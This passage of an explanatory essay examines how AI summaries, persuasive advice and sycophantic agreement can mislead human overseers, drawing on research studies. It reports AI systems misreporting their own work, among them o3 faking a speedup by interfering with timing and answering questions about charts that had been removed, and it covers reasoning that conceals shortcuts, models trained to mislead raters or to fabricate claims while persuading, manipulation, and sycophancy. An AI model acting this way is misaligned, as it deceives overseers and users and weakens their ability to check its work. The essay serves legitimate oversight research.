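Brevity alone doesn't explain this. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. A university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than those experts did, and the study did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified.

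*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that lay readers take past-tense conclusions much more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers do. Keeping the past tense in a summary might therefore do little for lay readers, who would over-generalise anyway. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" is more likely to mislead an expert overseer who treats them as different claims.

Newer models still change how certain a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them for newspaper readers and patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain without being told which was the original. People agree only weakly on this, but its judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical person's did. Across five widely used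 models, the rewriting changed the certainty of 12.5% to 75.3% of sentences, depending on the model and the task.

The researchers then ran two of the tasks on larger models. The shares of sentences that each made more or less certain were:

| Model | Science news: more certain | Science news: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
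| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Belem and colleagues describe a general bias towards overstating certainty. That fits the radiology results, but GPT-5.4 made science news more tentative twice as often as more confident. An overseer therefore can't correct for the problem by treating every summary as slightly overconfident.

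Repetition can add to the distortion. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a radiology sentence once, it raised the certainty in 20% of cases. After it had paraphrased its own output five times, the certainty was higher in 40% of cases. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Anthropic's method of summarising transcripts and then summarising the summaries also has a model rework its own output, but in fewer steps.

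The models preserved certainty better in whole documents than in single sentences. When the five original models worked on 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. For radiology reports, the share was 2% to 5%. The researchers validated their sentence-level method against human judgements but have not done the same for their document-level method.

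Nobody has a reliable fix. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. These instructions cut the share of altered sentences in news rewriting from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but that balance does little to help a reader who relies on one particular sentence.

The two studies even found opposite effects of *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero, because this cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that zero temperature made changes in certainty more common. The studies used different models and measured different faults, so both results may be right.

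### Emphasis, order and the reader's choice

A change of emphasis is harder to count. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had a model label each source text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, then counted how often the two labels differed. They also split each source into thirds and found that 4% to 8% of summaries resembled the beginning noticeably more than the middle.

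UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that labels differed in 26.5% of cases in a later round of this research. The researchers also had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. The readers said they would buy the product 84% of the time after a summary and 52% of the time after an original review, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*.

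This test rightly compares decisions, but the 32-point gap is weak evidence about typical summaries. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers looked for examples of extreme reframing, such as clearly negative reviews that had become positive. In the 2025 version of the study, which used older models, only 1% to 2% of product-review summaries went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy.

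A changed label also doesn't always mean the summary is faulty. One customer in the 2025 study praised a tablet at length, complained about its storage, and eventually returned it. The AI summary focused on the complaints and the return, which changed the label from neutral to negative, so the summary counted as a distortion. For someone deciding whether to buy the tablet, the return may be the most useful fact in the review.

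Even rare distortions can do a lot of harm if they occur where accuracy matters most. *Soft Deception by Design* analysed AI summaries of hotel reviews and found that they inflated sentiment most for poorer hotels and for hotels with few reviews. If summaries of test reports followed the same pattern, the reviewer would get the least accurate summaries for the systems that most needed to be rejected. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with those by human writers and found that the AI summaries often steered interpretation more through what they stressed and left out. This kind of framing was more common in summaries about science and public health.

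The order in which people read a summary and its source also affects what they conclude. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) asked 278 people to judge four products. Participants saw a product description, then either an AI summary or customer reviews, then the other. The summaries were real Amazon summaries, rewritten to be positive or negative. Whichever people read first anchored their opinion. Reviews could shift an opinion formed from a summary, but a summary could not shift one formed from reviews.

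Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even where the summary had influenced them more. Pearson and colleagues similarly found that people misjudged how much they had relied on advice. Reading the original evidence can still correct a first impression, which is encouraging for overseers. But an overseer can't read tens of thousands of transcripts the way a shopper can read a handful of reviews in a minute.

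### News answers

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised a test of how AI assistants convey the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. The EBU and BBC toolkit for developers defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

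Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of answers, the assistant gave no source, gave one that nobody could verify, or cited one that did not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked necessary context. Some answers had more than one of these problems. Missing context is the most relevant of them for the reviewer, because every sentence in such an answer can be true. Some distortions involved a single word, as when ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested a lack of "preparation".

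DW (2025), one of the broadcasters, reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had produced each answer. But they knew they were judging AI products that compete with their employers for readers, so they may have been strict. The assistants were also improving. The share of BBC-rated answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

AI did better in an August 2026 test of how well it rejects false stories. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used questions built on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries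 above search results did worse. The test doesn't show whether the 45% figure has fallen, because a chatbot can reject a false story and still summarise a true one badly.

### When a system reports on its own work

In the cases so far, the source was separate from the summary, so a determined reader could check one against the other. An AI agent that writes up its own work may also control the record of that work. If it takes a shortcut and doesn't log it, the reviewer could open all 40 findings and see nothing wrong.

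The plainest unfaithful summaries overstate the model's success. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and checked whether its models answered anyway. Its older model o3 answered as if the chart were there 87% of the time, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In a sample representing ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or what it had done. Even at the lower rate, an overseer who receives hundreds of reports a week may get several that are deceptive.

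A summary that gives only a model's final score can be accurate but useless if the model took a shortcut to get it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a case in which METR asked o3 to write a faster version of a program. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its solution appeared fast.

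Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit a shortcut they used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

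These are 2025 models, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. Written reasoning also sometimes discloses why a model chose its answer. When Sonnet 5 chose the tidy answer over the rigorous one during training, it wrote down why, but someone who read only the answer would not have known that the model had considered anything else.

### Descriptions chosen for approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in the 2010s that AI systems should take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. According to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later restatement, the attraction is that such a system would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to. Christiano applied the same idea to descriptions. When material is too large or complex for a person to take in, the system replaces it with a compact representation,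 choosing the one the overseer would rate most highly.

Whether training a system on overseers' ratings produces faithful summaries depends on what the overseers know when they give the ratings. An overseer who has studied all 40 findings will mark down a summary that omits the data leak, but one who has seen only the summary won't know about the leak and may well prefer the version without it, since it reads more clearly and leads to a firmer recommendation. Developers who train a system on ratings from overseers who saw only the summary reward it for leaving out findings when that makes the summary more appealing.

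The system can pick 8 findings out of 40 in about 77 million ways, and about 49 million of them leave out both serious findings. Every one of those summaries could consist entirely of true sentences, and training only has to push the system towards the ones reviewers like.

Christiano's remedy is to let most actions go ahead unreviewed but examine a small, unpredictable fraction very carefully. The system then does best by choosing every action as if the overseer were about to examine it. For example, the reviewer could read all 40 findings behind one report in every eight. That takes as much reading as opening 5 random findings behind every report, and over many reports it turns up the same number of serious findings. But only a full reading lets the reviewer judge whether the summary's emphasis and overall impression were right.

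The reviewer still has to recognise a serious finding when they see it. For highly technical evidence, they may need help from another AI system, whose explanation is another compact description that somebody has to rate. As part of a programme called Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Christiano proposes dividing a hard evaluation into smaller questions that AI assistants help a person to answer. This works only if the person can check the assistants' answers to the smaller questions, and if those answers combine into a sound judgement of the whole.

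## Advice selected because it persuades

An overseer's approval of an argument depends partly on how good the argument is and partly on the overseer's mistakes about it. Choosing the arguments that overseers approve of therefore also selects for errors they miss, even if nobody intends to mislead them.

### The best of 1,000 arguments

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an adviser can produce 1,000 arguments for releasing the new AI system, and the reviewer receives the one they will find most convincing. For each argument,

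apparent quality = true quality + persuasion error

True quality is how strongly the argument supports release. Persuasion error is how much the reviewer overrates the argument, and a negative value means the reviewer underrates it. Both average zero, so an argument with a true quality of zero is an ordinary one. The standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average, is 1 for true quality and 2 for persuasion error. These invented numbers describe a reviewer whose impressions depend more on persuasion than on substance.

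If true quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 1 + 4 = 5. Apparent quality then has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. The highest of 1,000 values from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning argument's apparent quality is about 3.24 × √5 ≈ 7.2. True quality accounts for one-fifth of the variance and, on average, one-fifth of the winner's score, so about 1.4 of the 7.2 is true quality and 5.8 is error.

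The winning argument is usually better than an ordinary one, though it is worse about one time in twenty, and it looks five times as strong as it is. The reviewer will probably never see the argument with the highest true quality, which would have scored about 3.2 on that measure.

| Arguments to choose from | Standard deviation of persuasion error | Winner's apparent quality | Winner's true quality |
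|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Halving the reviewer's error raises the winning argument's true quality from 1.4 to 2.3, slightly more than searching a million arguments instead of a thousand would. It also lowers that argument's apparent quality, because error adds less to it.

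A reviewer who knew both standard deviations could remove the exaggeration by dividing every apparent quality by five, however many arguments the adviser had tried. But the reviewer still wouldn't see the better arguments that the adviser passed over, or the case against release, which might look just as strong if another adviser had searched for it.

The model is optimistic, partly because very large errors are extremely rare in it. Suppose instead that one argument in a hundred contains a trick that adds 20 points to its apparent quality. About 10 of the 1,000 arguments would contain the trick, one of them would almost certainly win, and the winner's average true quality would fall to about 0.7.

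The model also assumes that good arguments are as easy to oversell as bad ones. In practice, a sound argument may need caveats that make it less convincing. If true quality and persuasion error had a correlation of −0.5, picking the most convincing argument would do no better than picking one at random, and with a stronger negative correlation it would do worse than random.

### Training on human approval

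*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) selects for highly rated answers over many small steps. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Developers don't usually select more directly, such as by generating 1,000 reports and sending the most convincing one.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training improves a model's ratings but makes the model worse at what the ratings were supposed to measure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer can look sourced when it isn't, and that people can tell only by checking. Checking takes a lot of work, so raters often skip it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail.

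In the best-known experiment on this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. They paid people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct, with a bonus for judging correctly. The 35 people who judged the story answers could read the story and had three minutes for each answer. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

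Training barely made the models' answers more accurate, but people approved them more often and accepted a larger share of the wrong ones.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with ratings from a general preference model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, with ratings from a model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
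| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges were making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

In a later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and describe serious flaws that cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. The software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the ratings was never given the story at all. Some of the programming problems were also cut short.

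When the critics fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The reward hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, but the model then learned very little. The original result therefore seems fragile, and the missing text may not fully explain it.

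The original researchers replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that common training software often cuts long inputs. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the rating model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This seems a fair reason to withhold it from the rating model, since a reviewer who reads a report but not the test log is in much the same position. It is a weaker reason to withhold most of the story from the model that had to answer, because an adviser can usually read the whole log.

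The selection model helps explain both results. If neither the adviser nor the judge can tell which answer is right, training can select only for persuasion error. Once both can see the evidence, being right becomes an easier way to win approval. Wen and colleagues showed that a model trained under bad conditions can mislead careful people, but they did not show how often normal training produces such a model.

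Access to the facts doesn't always prevent the problem, though. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), researchers either told an AI assistant whether something had a certain feature or left this unknown, then counted how often it claimed the feature was there. When the assistant had been told the feature was missing, it made this false claim 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the truth was unknown, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. This was a small model, Llama-3-8b, so the figures may not apply to current advisers. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general risk, and note that misleading behaviour has appeared in real products whose developers trained on users' feedback. Training on such feedback can also lead to flattery.

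Developers can also explicitly train models to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. Training made them more persuasive but less honest. In arguments about court cases with a stubborn listener, one model's fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained model used false information at a rate of 0.73 with a neutral listener and nearly 1.0 with a stubborn one. An overseer who is merely hard to convince may therefore make an adviser's training worse. In the selection model, the judge improves by making smaller errors rather than by demanding a higher score.

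### Political persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested a real version of the selection model. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. In some conversations, the system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. Among the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

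Those effects are small, perhaps because 12 drafts from one model resemble each other. The differences were larger between combinations of model, training and instructions. On average, an AI made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. In the most persuasive combinations, it made 22.1, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 on average.

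The total number of claims a model made predicted how persuasive it was, and the falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong, so the loss of accuracy looks like a by-product of making so many.

A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. The researchers recruited elite debaters, including four world champions, gave them time to prepare, and paid them bonuses for success. AI changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised for about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them.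 Compared with a neutral conversation, AI also increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

Again, the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. A short report might therefore sway an overseer less easily than a long one, although nobody has studied this with test reports.

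People could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. In the selection model's terms, these judges had a large persuasion error that they were unaware of.

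When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for public opinion but less so for oversight. A reviewer may have to approve a release within days, and the release can't be undone just because the argument for it seems weaker months later. Someone who works with an AI adviser every day is also persuaded again before the earlier effect has faded.

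Overseers may do better than these participants, because most participants were online volunteers talking about policies they had no power over, whereas an overseer may know the subject and can ask for the underlying evidence. But knowledge helped participants only a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

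### Persuasion and manipulation

An AI adviser that changes a reviewer's mind with good evidence is doing its job. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The paper counts manipulation as a harm in itself, even if the person doesn't change their mind or ends up making a good decision.

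The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. A third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone.

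In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other model. But the two models were about equally effective at changing people's views, and both usually did so more than the cards. Results differed in the other areas. For supplements, the model told to manipulate was better at reversing people's preferences, while the other model was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

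Counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict how far an adviser will change someone's mind. A report can mislead a reviewer without using any such tactics, and may fail to even if it uses many. The experiments can't show how much real harm manipulation does, because the supplements and investments were fictional and, for ethical reasons, the stakes were small.

### Wei Dai's two problems

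These experiments mostly concern opinions. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that AI could also corrupt people's values. Dai described two problems, one that well-meaning AI systems might cause by accident and one that people might cause on purpose.

Dai's argument begins with machine-learning systems, which tend to work well on inputs like those they learned from but can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. People can also find *adversarial examples*, inputs chosen to make a system fail. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a limited range of situations, and outside that range their judgements may be close to random. As a possible everyday example, Dai suggests that some ineffective charities succeed because they appeal to the part of the mind that judges whether an action helps others.

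Even an AI that is trying to help could push people into unfamiliar situations. It could give them power or new options faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or invent entertainment that some part of them can't resist. If someone asks it for moral arguments, it could sincerely produce ones that are extremely persuasive but wrong. An AI that looks for whatever a person most wants is also, in effect, searching for cases in which the person's judgement fails. This is the selection model applied to values instead of arguments, since the option a person rates highest out of a vast number is likely to be one they overrate.

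Dai's second problem is deliberate attack. If many people have powerful AI systems, some will use them to change other people's values for their own benefit. An attacker can check whether the target now holds the desired view, and it's easier to train an AI to do something when success is easy to measure. A defender has no such test, because it's unclear how to separate manipulation from useful discussion. Cutting off all contact would stop the attack but would also stop the person from learning from others. People who are sure of their values lose less by blocking outside influence, so Dai expects attacks to favour them over people still working out what they believe.

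One objection is that values can't be wrong by their own standard. If someone's values lead them to prefer a strange outcome, it's unclear what could make that preference a mistake. Dai admits to having no formal answer but thinks some values are plainly more arbitrary than others. For example, a value with a deep justification seems less arbitrary than one produced by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. The definition of value corruption used here avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on what the person would reject on careful, uninfluenced reflection, but it doesn't explain how anyone could find that out.

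Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks. Shah agrees that quick, intuitive judgements could be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. But people can also reason explicitly and notice when they don't know something, which should help them recognise when a situation is misleading them. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved.

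Dai accepts that explicit reasoning may reach the right answer given enough time and honest people to reason with, but in the short run it often fails. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but they can also be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. Dai thinks this check may work against other people much of the time but would probably fail against a much stronger persuader. The 2026 experiments give some support to Dai's view, since people discussing an issue in writing still couldn't recognise false claims. But those people had only about 15 minutes, not the long reflection that Shah's reply depends on.

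Dai also pointed out that in a fast-moving world, even a cautious AI might need to ask its overseer about many uncertain matters, and that these questions could corrupt the overseer. Shah suggested that the AI could help people develop a theory of value corruption and put off any risky questions until the theory was complete. Dai doubted that AI would help much with the philosophical problems involved unless people had already made progress on them. Shah saw no good argument for that view.

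### Can defenders recognise manipulation?

Paul Christiano disputes the claim that attack is easier than defence. If an attacker's AI generates many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead a particular person, it has to predict how each message would affect them. An equally capable defender's AI could make the same prediction and warn the person or block the message. Recognising manipulation should therefore take about as much sophistication as producing it.

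Christiano adds a more precise argument, in which X is the conclusion a person would reach after ideal deliberation. The person's AI can't observe X, so it treats the conclusion they actually reach as evidence about X. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, it can predict how a message will distort the person's conclusion and allow for that. The attacker then can't expect the message to push the AI's estimate of X in any particular direction. A reviewer who divides every apparent quality by five makes a similar correction.

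This argument holds only if the defender has an equally good AI and the same information. The reviewer with the sixty-page report may have neither, because the only adviser involved works for the product team. An AI that recognises an error may also struggle to convince a judge of it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training models to challenge each other's answers, reports that a critic model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a judge of the correct verdict.

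Dai's main answer is that the hardest attack to detect would look exactly like an honest conversation. An AI could discuss ethics or philosophy as a thoughtful person would, while choosing each remark to lead its target to a particular conclusion. The target might make a philosophical mistake that neither they nor their own AI would be able to notice. Detecting such mistakes reliably would require knowing which kinds of reasoning lead to true philosophical conclusions, and nobody has worked that out.

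Christiano accepts part of this. The defender's AI could tell which of two remarks pushes harder towards a conclusion. But it can't see the remarks that the attacker considered and rejected, so it may not know whether someone is steering the conversation or whether good reasoning leads to that conclusion. Christiano expects that, over time, the errors will show a pattern of pointing in the same direction. He thinks the problem arises mainly when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't, or when the defender has chosen to rely on other people's judgement.

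A filter that looks for such patterns could also do harm. Dai imagines an AI that flags possible manipulation whenever someone changes their mind in a direction it didn't predict. People who had honestly reached a new moral view might then hesitate to share it, in case other people's filters treated them as victims of manipulation, and moral progress would depend on what the filters allowed.

Christiano's case is stronger for questions with checkable answers, because a defender can train its AI on correct answers, much as Wen and colleagues did when they rewarded a model for being right. Dai's case is stronger for questions of value, which have no agreed answer to train on. No experiment has yet tested whether AI advice corrupts values in the sense defined here. Such a test would require knowing what people would have concluded without the influence.

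The reviewer's decision involves a question of fact, whether the new system leaks confidential data, and a question of value, how much risk to strangers is acceptable to launch earlier. A second adviser with access to the test log could expose a false claim about leaks. But if the reviewer accepts more risk after reading a persuasive case for it in the report, a second adviser may be unable to tell whether the reviewer has learned something or been talked into it.

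## Agreement that reinforces beliefs

An adviser can also strengthen an overseer's mistaken belief just by agreeing with it. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on human ratings encourages it, because people tend to rate agreement highly. A sycophantic adviser pushes each person further in the direction they were already leaning, rather than towards a conclusion chosen in advance, as a persuader would.

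### How three agreements turn 10% into 88%

Suppose the test log records a leak of confidential data, and the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the test was faulty and nothing really leaked. The reviewer mentions this possibility to the adviser, who agrees that the test looks faulty. The reviewer counts the agreement as evidence and asks which part of the test went wrong. The reviewer is now assuming that the test was faulty, so the adviser's answer is unlikely to mention that the leak may be real. By the third exchange, the reviewer is asking how to describe the faulty test in the release notes.

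The effect is easiest to calculate in odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies these odds by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. If the reviewer thinks the adviser is four times likelier to agree when the test really was faulty, three agreements give

(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

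which is a probability of 64/73, or about 88%. But this adviser would have agreed either way. The correct multiplier is 1, and the correct probability is still 10%.

Real advisers sometimes disagree, so their agreement is some evidence. Suppose half of an adviser's replies agree automatically and the other half are honest, agreeing 80% of the time if the test was faulty and 20% if it wasn't. Overall, the adviser agrees 90% of the time if the test was faulty and 60% if it wasn't, so each agreement should multiply the odds of a fault by only 1.5. Three agreements would raise the probability from 10% to 27%. The reviewer should still take an objection from this adviser as seriously as one from an honest adviser, because only the honest replies ever disagree.

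These calculations also treat the three agreements as separate pieces of evidence. An honest adviser that answers three versions of the same question from the same log has given only one piece of evidence, which would raise the probability to 31%.

### Models of belief spirals

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a user who always applies Bayes' rule correctly. The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then finds two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells the user about one. When it replies impartially, it picks the fact at random. When it replies sycophantically, it gives whatever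 would most strengthen the view the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary.

For each level of sycophancy, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many ended in a spiral, where the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. A spiral takes 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones, so with an impartial chatbot it happens less than 1% of the time. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the conversations led to a spiral, because the replies no longer contained any information about which claim was true. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinion.

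This ideal user reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The result also depends on the chatbot's replies following the user's view and on the user having no other source of information.

Limiting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer but did not prevent them. Each fact has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, but a sycophantic chatbot with two facts to choose from can find a misleading one 64% of the time. With ten facts, it could find one 99.4% of the time. The chatbot in the simulations had only two, so the results may understate how much a truthful but sycophantic adviser could mislead people by choosing from a log of 40 findings.

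Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew how the chatbot chose its replies, but not how often it was sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user noticed the sycophancy and discounted the replies. A chatbot that stated only true facts misled this informed user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

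In the model, then, knowing about sycophancy protects users almost completely. This follows from a general property of Bayesian reasoning. If someone starts out 50% sure of a claim and understands how the adviser works, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that even a small increase in risk matters for a product with a billion users, but all the large effects come from users who wrongly trust the chatbot to be impartial.

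Real users know much less than the informed user about how a chatbot picks its replies. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. The sceptical people behaved roughly like the informed user, but a warning label would probably do little for the others.

In later models, the chatbot changes as well. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes one, by Gallacher, in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) finds a threshold of sycophantic feedback above which a user's beliefs can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) also accounts for the influence of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so a chatbot that has agreed once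 may keep agreeing partly to stay consistent.

### Examples that fit the guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as biased sampling. A sycophantic adviser draws examples that would be typical if the user's current guess were right, instead of drawing them from the world as it is, as an unbiased adviser would. They prove that if users treat these examples as ordinary evidence, their beliefs don't move on average, although each user becomes more certain.

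In the proof, the chance of seeing a particular example is the average of its chances under each hypothesis, weighted by how likely the user is to propose that hypothesis. If users propose hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, this average equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and leave the original belief.

Suppose 100 reviewers each start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the test was faulty. After long conversations with such an adviser, about 10 will be nearly certain that it was faulty and about 90 will be nearly certain that it wasn't, whether or not it was. The reviewer in the odds example did worse because they kept raising an explanation they considered unlikely. Overseers who mostly ask about the reassuring explanation are in the same position.

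Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they proposed a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
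|---|---|---|
| From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" will become more confident after seeing 8-10-12 but will have to think again after seeing 2-8-14. A chatbot with no instructions on how to choose examples had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, where the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule. Praise therefore seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples.

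The difference in discovery rates between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it was not statistically significant. About 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses were confirmed, which may have distorted the confidence figures. But the gap between 29.5% and 5.9% is large, and it appeared with a current chatbot that had no instructions to be sycophantic.

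### Experiments on disputes and politics

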